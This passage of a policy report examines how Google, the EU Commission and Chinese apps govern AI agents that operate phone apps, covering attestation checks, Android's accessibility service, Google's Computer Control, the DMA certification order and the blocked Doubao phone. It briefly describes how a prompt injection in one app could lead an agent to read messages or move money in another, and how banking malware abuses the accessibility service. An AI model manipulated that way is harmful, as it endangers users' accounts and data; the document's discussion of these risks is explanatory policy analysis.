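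These services could have excluded GrapheneOS without being hostile to it. A developer who wants to reduce fraud can turn on a check that nearly all customers pass, and may never think about the few who fail. Similarly, a bank might turn on the access-risk signal to stop scammers from controlling customers' phones remotely, and unintentionally shut out personal agents too.

### How far the 2026 check repeats the 2023 proposal

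Writing for EFF, Doctorow (2026) argues in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that the QR check is as bad as Web Environment Integrity. In both, a visitor passes a website's check with evidence from a device that a large vendor approves, and even an honest visitor can't produce that evidence with an unapproved device.

But the 2023 proposal could have run silently on every page, while the QR code interrupts people, and a shop that showed it to every customer would lose sales. Site owners choose whether to use the code and can limit it to suspicious traffic, with rules based on a risk score, an internet address or a bot's verified identity. EFF's worry about ad blockers also applies much less to the QR code than to the earlier proposal, because the check covers the phone and not the browser on the visitor's computer, so somebody on a laptop can keep an ad blocker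 running and still pass.

In these respects Apple's Private Access Tokens are closer to Web Environment Integrity, because they work in the background, but they caused far less protest. GrapheneOS argues that this is because few sites would have been willing to lock out everyone without Apple hardware, so the tokens could only make things easier for Apple's customers. Google's position is different, because a check that accepts both iPhones and certified Android phones covers nearly everyone with a smartphone. Sites would be more tempted to require such a check, since they would lose few customers.

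Web Environment Integrity was a 2023 proposal to change web standards, so other browser makers could object before anyone used it. Google could add the QR code to a product it already controlled, and every reCAPTCHA customer automatically became a Fraud Defense customer. EFF exaggerates when it equates the current, optional check with the 2023 proposal. Its concern about where this leads is more reasonable, since Google could drop the puzzles or require stricter hardware checks without asking a standards body.

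### Adoption and regulators

Zhen writes that Google's fraud network protects more than 14 million domains and half of the Fortune 100. Google could offer the QR code across this network, but these figures don't show how many sites use it. Since the code was still in private preview in June, use was probably very small until at least late July. InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* reports that the first 10,000 assessments a month are free, so cost is unlikely to limit adoption much.

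Regulators have done little in public about attestation. A GrapheneOS user complained about Play Integrity to the European Commission team that enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes duties on designated large platforms. The user posted the team's reply under the title *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. In it, the team promised to take the information into account and mentioned continuing talks with Google's parent company, but did not mention any investigation of Play Integrity.

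The European Commission has been more active on AI services. On July 16, 2026, it adopted a decision on how Google must give competing AI services access to 11 Android features, under a law that entitles them to the same access as Google's own services, according to the Commission. But those duties apply to Google, so they may not help a user whose bank blocks its app while an agent is running.

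## Who may control other apps on Android

An agent that works through a phone's apps needs access from the operating system before a bank or shop can decide whether to block it. Android keeps each app in a sandbox, so other apps normally can't read its data or press its buttons. The accessibility service is the main exception that ordinary developers can use, and since January 2026 Google's store rules have barred general AI agents from using it. Google has built a better way for its own assistant, Gemini, to operate apps. In July the European Commission ordered Google to share it with competitors.

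### What the accessibility service can do

An app that uses the accessibility service can read and operate almost any other app without the cooperation of that app's maker. It can also watch what the user does, as Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* explains.

Criminals want the same powers. Banking malware often poses as a harmless app, such as a document reader, and persuades the victim to turn on the accessibility service. It can wait until the victim opens the bank's app, read the balance, fill in a transfer and tap the button to confirm it. If the bank sends a one-time code by text message, a thief with only a stolen password would still need the phone, but malware already on the phone can read the code when it appears on the screen.

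Honest developers came to rely on the service because Android had no other general way for them to press another app's buttons. Tasker, a long-established automation tool, lets people write rules for their phones, but they have to set up every action in advance. Some launchers, which replace the home screen, also use the service.

Even Google has used Android's accessibility interface to control other apps. At its 2025 developer conference, the company showed an experimental assistant, Project Astra, finding a document online, scrolling through it and then searching YouTube for a related video. According to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), the prototype recorded the screen through one Android interface and sent taps through the accessibility interface. It was slow and took over the whole phone while it worked, so an incoming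 call could have disrupted it.

### Google's rules since 2021

Google's first major restriction was mostly paperwork. Since November 3, 2021, developers whose apps target Android 12 and use the AccessibilityService API have had to declare this and get approval from Google Play. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* describes the declaration, which includes a video of the app in use. Unless an app is mainly for people with disabilities, it must also show users a separate notice about the data it reads and get their active consent.

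Apps for people with disabilities can declare themselves accessibility tools and skip the notice. Google says assistants don't qualify. Its example is a voice-activated assistant for the general public, which might help someone with a motor impairment but isn't mainly meant for that. Assistants therefore also can't get the exemption that accessibility tools have from the access-risk warnings banks can use.

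The rule that matters most for agents took effect on January 28, 2026. According to Google's *Preview* of the policy, developers can't request the service for an app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". Google called this a clarification of existing rules and said that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

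Fixed scripts are still allowed. A user may have a tool open a timesheet app and tap "Start" on arriving at the office, because a person chose each step. The same tool isn't allowed to take the instruction "book me a cheap table for Friday" and work out the steps itself. This distinction is sensible because people can check a script before they run it. But it doesn't match the risk of harm very closely, since a script that pays the wrong person every month does more damage than an agent that books the wrong restaurant.

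Verified accessibility tools are also exempt from this rule when they act autonomously for their core purpose of helping people with disabilities. A company could therefore offer an agent that orders groceries for blind customers, but could not offer the same agent to everyone.

### What the store forbids and what Android blocks

These rules apply to apps distributed through Google Play. If a developer breaks them, Google can suspend the app or close the developer's account, but the accessibility service works as before. Someone who installs an agent from outside Google Play can still turn the service on for it.

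The January rule is therefore a weak defense against malware, because malware developers already lie on declaration forms, though it does give Google's reviewers a clear ground for removing an app. It mainly affects companies that intend to comply. An AI company with millions of users on Google Play is unlikely to risk its listing for one feature.

Android 17 itself can block apps from using the accessibility service, but only for people who turn on Advanced Protection Mode, which strengthens safeguards against attacks. Android Authority found that in the second test version, the mode blocked every app not classified as an accessibility tool and withdrew the permission from apps that already had it. Its testers could no longer give the permission to dynamicSpot, an app that displays floating notifications, unless they switched the mode off. They expected the finished version to include the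 block too.

| App that uses the accessibility service | Google Play's policy | Android's usual settings | Android 17 test version in Advanced Protection Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen reader | Allowed | User can turn it on | User can turn it on |
| Automation tool with fixed rules | Allowed after declaration and consent | User can turn it on | Blocked |
| General AI agent from Google Play | Forbidden | User can turn it on | Blocked |
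| General AI agent from elsewhere | Does not apply | User can turn it on | Blocked |

The third column matters most for most people, so a determined user can still run an agent this way. If Google made the block standard on all phones, users could no longer do this, and many automation tools would also stop working.

### The route Google built for Gemini

Google's Computer Control framework replaces the improvised method used in the Astra demonstration. Suppose a user asks Gemini to reorder last week's groceries. Gemini requests a session for the supermarket's app, and Android prompts the user for permission. Android then runs the app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, so the user can keep using the phone. Gemini takes screenshots of the app to work out what to do, then sends taps and text. The user can watch, take over or stop the task.

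Under Google's *Android Computer Control*, a session can cover up to six apps, which the assistant uses one after another, and only one session can run at a time. Android Authority found in Android's code that the system can also keep the assistant from opening any app outside the session. An agent using the accessibility service has no such boundary.

Ordinary apps can't get this access because it requires a special permission, which Android gives only to apps whose digital certificates are on a list in the operating system. Google's documentation describes the framework as one for assistants that phone makers install before sale. A phone maker could in principle preload a competitor's assistant, but the Commission found that Google reserved the framework for its own services. When 9to5Google looked at the permission in an early 2026 test version of Android, the Google app, which runs Gemini,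 was the only app listed.

Google announced the feature to developers in February 2026, weeks after the store rule took effect. Google's *The Intelligent OS* describes a trial on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and some Pixel 10 models, covering selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the US and Korea. By May, Google was expanding it to other kinds of apps and to watches, cars and glasses, according to the Android Developers Blog. Google says in *Android’s Agentic Future* that Gemini starts a task only when the user tells it to, and that the company designed it to ask before buying anything.

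Google also offers a more cooperative method called App Functions. A developer publishes a list of an app's actions, each described in ordinary language, and an assistant can call them without reading the screen. App Functions resembles the Model Context Protocol but runs on the phone. On a Galaxy S26, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat, and Gemini calls a function in Samsung's Gallery app and shows the results. App Functions was still small in May, when the Android Developers Blog reported that it supported tasks from 25 apps.

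The two methods give the app's owner very different amounts of control. With App Functions, a supermarket could let assistants fill a basket but not pay, or it could publish no functions. With Computer Control, Google tells developers that they don't have to change anything and that the user's permission is enough. In its guidance, Google mentions that an assistant may limit which apps it automates, but describes no way for an app to opt out.

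### Is this about security or about Gemini?

Google has a good security case against agents that use the accessibility service. The permission covers nearly every app, so a prompt injection in one app could lead an agent to read messages or move money in another. Computer Control reduces this danger by limiting the agent to apps the user has approved.

But that is also a reason to move other companies' agents to Computer Control. Google instead closed the old route to them on Google Play and opened the new one to Gemini. Security explains the first decision better than the second. The same malicious text can manipulate both a preloaded assistant and one the user installs, so the phone maker's choice of assistant isn't much of a safeguard by itself.

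Google could fairly defend a short delay because the framework was new, but that wouldn't explain why it offered competitors no test they could pass or date by which they could apply. The framework was a trial on a few phones, and Google said in February that it hoped to reach more developers and phone makers with Android 17.

Google's commercial motive is clear. An assistant that can order dinner is more useful than one that can only recommend a restaurant, and people who get used to Gemini doing it may not try another. *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) describes the security argument as part of a lobbying campaign against the Digital Markets Act. The argument could still be partly correct, since a company may have a selfish reason to point out a real risk.

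Shortly before the Commission's decision, the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel (2026) argued that only regulation would give competing AI services the same access to the operating system as the gatekeeper's own services. It noted that ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, and that people would have settled on their assistants by then.

### What the Commission ordered

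The Commission opened proceedings on January 27, 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted the final decision on July 16. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) makes clear that the measures are binding, although its title calls them guidance. The Commission specified how Google must carry out a duty it already had under the Digital Markets Act. It did not accuse Google of breaking the law or fine it.

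The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts the 11 Android features into four groups: ways to start an assistant, information about what the user is doing, actions in apps and on the phone, and the computing resources an assistant needs. The features include waking an assistant by voice, using the AI models already on the phone and running in the background. Google must provide access free of charge, on other makers' Android phones as well as its own, and the features must work as well for competitors as they do for Google. When Google adds something to one of these features for its own services, competitors must get it at the same time.

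Google also can't require an assistant to be the phone's default before giving it access. Under such a requirement, a user who wanted one company's agent just for shopping would have to make it their main assistant.

Five of the features are restricted, which means Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it can use them. These five include nearly everything a personal agent needs to act in other apps.

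| Restricted feature | What an assistant can do with it | Whose agreement the Commission mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Screen automation | Operate another app in a separate virtual window | The user |
| Structured on-device integration | Call actions that an app has published, such as "send a message" | The app and the user |
| System integration | Change settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | The user |
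| Centralized access to apps' data | Search data that apps have stored on the phone | The app and the user |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen and sensors to make suggestions unprompted | The user |

Screen automation is the Commission's term for what Computer Control does, and structured integration is what App Functions does.

Google must publish draft terms for the certification program by February 1, 2027, and consult on them. It must publish the final terms by May 1 and accept applications from that day. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks, so a company that applies immediately should have an answer by the end of May. Google must release the features with Android 18, and no later than August 1, 2027, except for the one that lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time, which it has until August 2028 to release.

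Gemini keeps its head start until then. The Commission originally proposed deadlines in early 2027, according to *Keeping the Gate* (2026), Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis of the measures.

### A gatekeeper that certifies its competitors

The Commission says that independent third parties will certify assistants "along with Google". According to Wolters Kluwer's reading of the measures, Google has a larger role than that suggests, because it writes the detailed conditions, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals.

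Some of the conditions are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer must keep up with new weaknesses in AI systems. These requirements are reasonable, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether an applicant meets them. Nobody knows how to make an agent fully resistant to prompt injection, so a strict reviewer could fail almost any applicant.

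The decision limits Google's discretion. The criteria must be objective and apply equally to everyone, Google can't add commercial requirements, and the four-week limit prevents it from leaving an application unanswered indefinitely. The Commission will see the draft terms three months before they become final. How open the program is will depend a good deal on what happens in those three months.

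Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant, but only if it has what the measures call "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause users serious and immediate harm. This power is easy to justify. If attackers found a way to make a popular assistant empty people's bank accounts, somebody would have to suspend it within hours, and Google is in the best position to do so.

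Wolters Kluwer objects that the measures don't say how strong the evidence for suspending an app must be, and that Google itself gathers that evidence. Its analysis compares the power to suspend apps to Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps remotely, which has a record of false alarms. Google would also have to decide whether to suspend its own product if Gemini had the same fault as a competitor's app. A small competitor suspended for even two weeks could lose many of its users, who would already have Gemini installed.

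According to the analysis, the decision is also hard to reconcile with what the Commission told Apple in March 2025, in a similar case about connecting headphones, watches and other devices to iPhones. In that case, the Commission wrote that the choice of who benefits from access "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". The most likely explanation, in Wolters Kluwer's view, is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones, which would be reasonable.

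The stronger criticism concerns oversight. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final measures require this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. The Commission also replaced several requirements for specific programming interfaces with requirements for equivalent results. A competitor can test whether a published command works, but it takes much longer to show that its assistant is slower or less reliable than Gemini and that Google is responsible.

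The Commission left the detailed standards to Google, though it could have relied on someone else's. In April, EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposed giving any app basic access but requiring certification for deep access under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, was arguing against the draft, and the final decision adopts something like its two levels.

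### Google's objection and its appeal

Google's main objection is that phone makers already vet the assistants with deep access, and that the order removes this check. Google wrote in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, published on the day of the decision, that the order would give outside apps powerful permissions "without these safeguards". Google's objection leaves out the certification program, which covers screen automation and the other most sensitive actions.

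Three weeks later Google asked that it and phone makers handle vetting, certification and enforcement, according to MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026). Since the decision already allows certification for five features, part of the remaining dispute is about who should do it. Google has a stronger case on features outside the program, such as access to the live feed from a phone's microphone, camera and screen, which could reveal as much as any of the five. Users still have to consent to that access, and EU privacy and security laws still apply.

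The Commission rejected the criticism. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). That is too strong, because certification can reduce the risk that an assistant leaks data it can access, but no regulator can rule it out.

Google has appealed to the EU's General Court (Sood, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, September 29, 2026). The appeal covers this decision and a separate one that requires Google to share search data with competitors. Google argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google's much-quoted warning of "irreversible harm" was about people's search queries, not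 about agents on phones.

Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). That is true of much of Android, where users can install and talk to a competing assistant. But it is hard to reconcile with Google's own documentation for Computer Control, which only assistants preloaded by a phone maker can use.

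Under EU law, an appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension. Google therefore still has to publish its draft terms by February 1, and the court may well not rule before Android 18 comes out.

### Whether an app may still refuse

The order binds only Google, not the supermarket, bank or airline whose app an assistant might use. The only apps it directly requires Google to open to certified assistants are some of Google's own, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and YouTube.

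An app can refuse an assistant that depends on published actions simply by publishing none. The Commission describes these actions as tasks that "the apps and the user have chosen to make available". An app can likewise keep its data from an assistant by adding none to the shared store on the phone.

Screen automation is different because the Commission mentions only the user's consent, and the technology doesn't need the app's help. An assistant could shop in a supermarket's app even if the supermarket had never heard of it. But the Commission's account doesn't give the assistant's maker a right to do this. The supermarket can still forbid agents in its terms, close the customer's account, or require a fingerprint at checkout that only the customer can provide. Many Chinese apps blocked the Doubao phone's agent even though it was part of the operating system.

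Google will have to decide whether the access-risk signal it supplies to banks should flag certified assistants, and that choice could matter more than the certificates. If the signal flags them, any bank can use it to turn them away. If Google exempts them, as it does reviewed screen readers, banks lose one of their few ways to detect an agent. Flagging competitors but not Gemini would be difficult to defend under an order that requires equal treatment.

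An app's owner, on the other hand, could probably admit Gemini and refuse all other agents. A food delivery company that likes Gemini's customers, for example, has no duty of equal treatment, because that duty falls on Google. Google already has relationships with some app owners, since Gemini's trial began with selected partners. Google's position would be weaker if it had asked for the exclusivity.

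Regulators can also use other powers against an app's owner. PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* reports that in June 2026 the Commission used emergency powers under ordinary competition law to make Meta restore competing AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp's interface for businesses. The order lets chatbot companies talk to their users through WhatsApp, but it doesn't let an agent read a user's chats or send messages from the user's account. Few apps are dominant enough to face a similar order.

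### Apple withheld its new Siri instead

Apple, which faces the same law, said that Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, would not be available in the EU when iOS 27 launched. Google instead released Gemini's features first and is dealing with the rules afterward, as MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* points out.

In its May response to the draft measures for Android, Apple (2026) argued that the Commission relied too heavily on consent screens, because people can't keep track of what several assistants may see and do over months, especially when one permission makes another more dangerous. Apple also complained that the draft gave Google no clear way to exclude a company that behaved badly. The final decision partly addresses both complaints through certification and suspension, though Apple would presumably want tighter control than either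 provides.

Apple's alternative was to put its own agent between competing assistants and apps. A competing assistant would send a request, such as to send a message or change a booking, to a trusted agent in the operating system, which would check it against what the user wanted before carrying it out. The assistant would not need access to the whole screen. MacRumors reports that Apple offered regulators a version of this, called a Trusted System Agent, for Siri AI.

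If malicious text fooled the competing assistant, Apple's agent might catch the strange request that followed. But a competitor could then do only what Apple's agent understood and allowed, so an assistant that was better than Siri at operating apps could not use that advantage. Apple could also see which tasks its competitors' customers asked for.

Apple said the Commission refused to engage with proposals that protected privacy and security. The Commission replied that Apple had failed to develop a solution meeting EU standards and had asked for a blanket exemption. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the proposals. Europeans with Android phones can use Gemini now and should be able to give competing agents similar powers in 2027. iPhone users in Europe did not get Siri AI at launch, and other assistants on their phones gained no new access as a result, because the law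 entitles competitors only to the access that Apple gives its own services.

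## How Chinese apps blocked the Doubao phone

In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, got its agent deep access to a phone through a deal with the phone's maker, ZTE, without any order from a regulator. The agent could operate any app on the phone, but within a week several of China's most important apps had blocked it. Some even stopped the phone's owners from logging in by hand.

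### An agent with the phone maker's own powers

The Nubia M153 went on sale on December 1, 2025, for 3,499 yuan (about $495). ZTE made the phone and ByteDance supplied the agent, the Doubao Mobile Assistant. They offered it as a preview for developers and people in the industry, and the first 30,000 phones sold quickly.

The agent had an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software insert taps and typing into other apps as if they came from the touchscreen. Users can turn on the accessibility service for an app they have downloaded, but they can't grant this permission. Android reserves it for software that the phone maker has signed, so ByteDance needed a manufacturer to sign its agent. One technician said the agent was "essentially set up as part of the operating system" (Lv, Li and Zheng, *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*).

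ByteDance had talked to Honor, Samsung and OPPO without reaching a deal, according to 虎嗅网's *「豆包二代手机」 幕后* (2026). Large phone makers mostly wanted to develop their own AI. ZTE shipped 65 million phones in 2012 but has since dropped out of the leading group, so it had more to gain from the partnership.

### The first six days

- **December 1:** The phone went on sale.
- **December 2 and 3:** WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged users out when the agent tried to operate it. LongPort's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* dates the first complaints to the evening of December 2. Users saw a message about "an abnormality in the login environment". On the evening of December 3 ByteDance switched off the agent's ability to operate WeChat, according to 钛媒体's *关于豆包手机二代，我最关心这10个问题*, a long review on a Chinese technology site.
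- **December 4:** Lv and colleagues reported that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank were telling users to disable the agent before they could continue.
- **December 5:** ByteDance announced that the agent would temporarily stop operating banking and payment apps, as PANews reported. It also restricted the agent in games with competitive rankings and in apps that pay users rewards for activity.
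- **December 6:** Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, its second-hand marketplace and its ticket seller Damai were refusing logins from the phone, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025). Tencent's game Honor of Kings could detect the agent and would start only by hand.

Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) adds the payment app Alipay to the list but doesn't give a date. ByteDance had therefore given up the agent's most valuable functions within five days of the launch, before any court had ruled on them.

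### Why control of the phone was not enough

INJECT_EVENTS let the agent press any button on the phone's screen. But WeChat accounts and bank balances are on companies' servers, so the agent can't do anything in an account if the company rejects its login.

Apps could detect the agent by its behavior. According to 钛媒体, later technical analyses attributed WeChat's block to the combination of injected taps and screen reading, which WeChat apparently treated like a script or a cheating plug-in. But Alibaba's apps also blocked people who opened them by hand, so they were probably detecting the phone itself or the software on it. An app can read the phone's model name, and every M153 came with the agent.

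That made blocking much easier than it is on the web, where a detector has to pick out a few agents among millions of ordinary visitors. A rule that refuses one phone model doesn't affect owners of other phones. Even if no M153 owner had used the agent, Taobao would have wrongly turned away only about 30,000 people. Refusing every Samsung Galaxy because some owners use an agent would turn away far more people who don't.

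ZTE could have tried to disguise the phone as another model, but the apps could then have looked for other traces. ZTE also needs government approval for its phones, which gave it good reason not to start trying to outwit the apps. The phone's owners had little leverage because living in China without WeChat is very difficult. 虎嗅网 reports that second-hand prices had passed 10,000 yuan but fell to between 2,000 and 3,000 after Tencent and Alibaba blocked the phone.

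### Security or traffic?

WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing risk controls. This is plausible for the first logouts. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) also attributes them to the way the agent imitated a person, and a system built to catch automated accounts would react to that without anyone at Tencent deciding to block it. But Tencent could have adjusted its controls to let the agent in, and ten months later it formally refused to.

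The banks had a better reason to block the agent. If a transfer went to a thief, they couldn't tell whether the customer had made it, the agent had made a mistake, or somebody had tricked the agent. ByteDance said the agent would never make payments or verify the user's identity. That restriction would help a lot if it always worked, but the banks had no way to check.

Users then found a privacy problem. Sacks describes a widely shared video, since removed, in which a user's bank balance was visible on other devices where they were logged in to Doubao. Other users tried it and saw card balances, unpaid bills and digital-currency wallets. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that ByteDance sent screenshots to its servers for processing but didn't store them there. Even if that is correct, the balance must have left the first device to appear on a second. ByteDance's promise not to keep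 screen content for training doesn't address users' worry about who could see their balance.

The phone's defenders thought the apps were protecting their traffic. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". An agent that places an order directly skips the advertisements and recommendations a user would otherwise see. ByteDance has its own commercial interest, because it also owns Douyin, a video app with a large shop. Some people in China have suggested using competition law to stop Doubao from steering its users to Douyin.

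Both explanations are partly right, but they don't apply equally to every company. Banks would probably have refused this agent even if it had come from a firm with no shopping or advertising business. It is harder to believe the same of Tencent and Alibaba, which compete with ByteDance in almost everything and have their own agents.

### Permission from the user and from the app

On the day the phone went on sale, a Chinese industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published a guideline on agent security. It states that an agent must not get around another app's verification measures by simulating the user's behavior. The Doubao agent did everything by imitating the user, so it was likely to break this rule whenever an app tried to check who was using it. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*,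 the guideline also discusses dual authorization and acknowledges that a robust system for it will take time.

Dual authorization means that an agent needs permission from both the user and the app. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a WeChat group to find out where everyone is meeting for dinner. The user can consent for their own account, but Tencent would also have to agree, and it might let the agent send messages but not read old ones.

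钛媒体's *智能体第一案，判了什么*, a column that supports dual authorization, makes two decent arguments for this. The other people in the group never agreed to let an agent read what they wrote. And if an agent leaks a customer's address and phone number, the customer may well blame the delivery app.

However, the second permission also lets an app's owner block a competitor while citing security. 宁 (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, reported in September that legal experts had raised this objection at a Fudan University seminar in Shanghai. Zhai Wei, who teaches economic law, argued that an agent is a tool that carries out its user's wishes and that Chinese law already lets people move their personal data between services. Zhai thought a dominant platform that refused agents without good reason might break the Anti-Monopoly Law. It might also break the unfair competition law's rule against "malicious incompatibility",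 which means deliberately making a product not work with someone else's. The lawyer Jiang Guoqiang cautioned that dominance is fairly difficult to prove in China.

The speakers broadly agreed that an agent shouldn't need the app's permission for everyday errands, but that payments justify an extra safeguard. Chi Cheng, also a lawyer, suggested dividing tasks by risk, so that the agent could look things up and book tickets, but the user would confirm or personally carry out anything that disposes of assets. The security argument supports this division better than it supports a general veto, because a bank's worry about transfers doesn't justify a shop stopping an agent from comparing prices.

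### What Chinese courts have decided

China had no binding rules on which agents an app may refuse when *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑* (杨, 2026) examined the question in the country's official science newspaper in August. Fang Yu, of an Internet Society of China committee on data security, told the newspaper that regulators should begin with administrative guidance, model cases and self-regulation, and turn these into law once the industry broadly agrees. Events in 2026 have roughly followed that path.

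On April 30 the Guangzhou Internet Court issued what 钛媒体 calls the first interim order in China against an agent. The defendant offered open-source software that used Android's accessibility service to tap and type for its users. A platform complained that the software got around its technical controls without permission. The court ordered the defendant to stop offering downloads, stop bypassing the controls, and delete its tutorials and the data concerned. It rejected the defense that the software was open source and non-profit.

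The order was harsher than the American injunction against Perplexity, which would have barred Comet from Amazon but still allowed it on the market. However, the order is temporary and applies to only one product. The column cites both the order and the American injunction, which the Ninth Circuit has since thrown out, as evidence that courts in both countries now require a platform's consent.

In September, the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026) included a case about automated tapping in a set of model cases, which show lower courts how to approach similar disputes. A company had sold a device that connected to a delivery rider's phone, refreshed the list of available orders and grabbed them faster than a person could. A court in Guangzhou ruled that this was unfair competition and awarded the platform's operators 3 million yuan, according to 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026).

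A platform could cite this case against agents because the device, like an agent, imitated a user's taps. But riders with the device took orders away from riders without it. An agent that buys up scarce concert tickets also deprives other customers, so it would be easier to attack under this reasoning than one that reorders groceries, which takes nothing from them.

### The second phone asks first

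ZTE and ByteDance were more careful with their next phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026) reported that regulators registered its AI model in July and approved the phone for mobile networks on September 1. These approvals allowed ZTE to sell the phone but didn't require apps to work with its agent. The phone went on sale on September 16, starting at 5,999 yuan, with around 200,000 units in stock, according to DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026).

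The new agent first looks for a direct connection to an app's service and taps on the screen only if there isn't one. It asks for a fingerprint before sensitive steps such as payment, and keeps a log that the app's owner can use to trace what it did.

On September 14 ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules for the agent's use of apps. 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) explains that an app's developer can allow the agent, refuse it, or forbid particular actions such as taking screenshots or simulating input. For the first 30 days, ByteDance treated no response as a refusal, except for the phone's built-in apps and ByteDance's own. After that it began to treat no response as consent and gave the agent access to the remaining apps gradually, depending on risk. If a developer refuses, the agent can open the app but the user has to do the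 rest.

Some Chinese commentators compare SAEP to robots.txt. But ByteDance has a stronger reason than most crawler operators to respect an app's refusal, because the apps have already shown they can lock out its customers.

李 (2026) reports in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* that developers had refused the agent access to 151 apps by October 14. Of these, 65 were linked to Tencent and 23 to Alibaba, together 58 percent of the total. The list also included the delivery company Meituan, the shopping app Pinduoduo, the country's largest bank, ICBC, and two AI chatbots, DeepSeek and Kimi. The chatbots compete with Doubao and don't hold users' money, so fraud concerns don't easily explain their refusal. A day later, 杨 (2026) gave the total as 155 in *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列*.

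A refusal under SAEP is supposed to affect only the agent, not someone using the app by hand. But in early October DoNews' *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* (2026) reported that Honor of Kings had kicked out some players who logged in on the new phone. The agent could hail a car and book flights and hotels, but couldn't order a meal through Taobao, Meituan or JD.com. Users joked that it was a phone for ByteDance's apps only. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, concluded that apps were "mostly not yet" willing to let an agent operate the phone.

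### WeChat lets in other phone makers

Tencent accepts some agents. In June 2026 Chinese media reported that WeChat was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo on a way for their assistants to send WeChat messages and start calls. *微信让路，但不让权* (彻诺, 2026) describes it as an agent-to-agent (A2A) system. The phone's assistant passes the request to WeChat, which carries it out if both the user and Tencent have authorized it. The assistant doesn't need to read the screen, and it can do only what Tencent chooses to offer.

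This is dual authorization in practice, and it gives users something new. Only weeks before the Doubao phone came out, users were complaining that WeChat seemed to stop Huawei's assistant from starting calls. 彻诺 argues that keeping assistants out had become risky for Tencent too, because phone makers could keep trying to operate WeChat through the screen. The Doubao phone may therefore have helped its competitors gain access to WeChat.

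Neither Nubia nor Doubao was among the announced partners. Tencent employees told 钛媒体 that the company prefers A2A because it is safer than screen automation. Safety is a good reason to use A2A, but it doesn't explain why ByteDance's agent can't use it too.

Tencent also has an agent inside WeChat, called Xiaowei. About a million people, mostly developers, were testing it in June, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯不当“AI老登”，微信Agent能否炸场？* (2026). It works with mini-programs, the small apps that shops and restaurants run inside WeChat. 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天* quotes a notice that Xiaowei will neither recommend nor use mini-programs that haven't connected to it. Shops can formally choose whether to connect, but a restaurant that depends on WeChat for its customers can't refuse Tencent as easily as Tencent can refuse ByteDance.

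Ant Group, which runs Alipay, is promoting its own protocol for trusted connections between agents, with more than 20 partners, according to ITBear科技资讯's *蚂蚁集团布局智能体安全* (2026). An agent may eventually need a separate arrangement with each of these groups.

### What is particular to China

The biggest difference between China and the US is how much of daily life in China depends on a few apps. WeChat and Alipay each combine payments with bookings, shopping and many other services, and they share little with outsiders. An agent blocked by Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan can't do most of what its users want. DoNews contrasts this with Meta's Muse, which can rely on email, credit cards and ordinary websites. American platforms can also block Muse, but many more of them would have to do so to make it useless.

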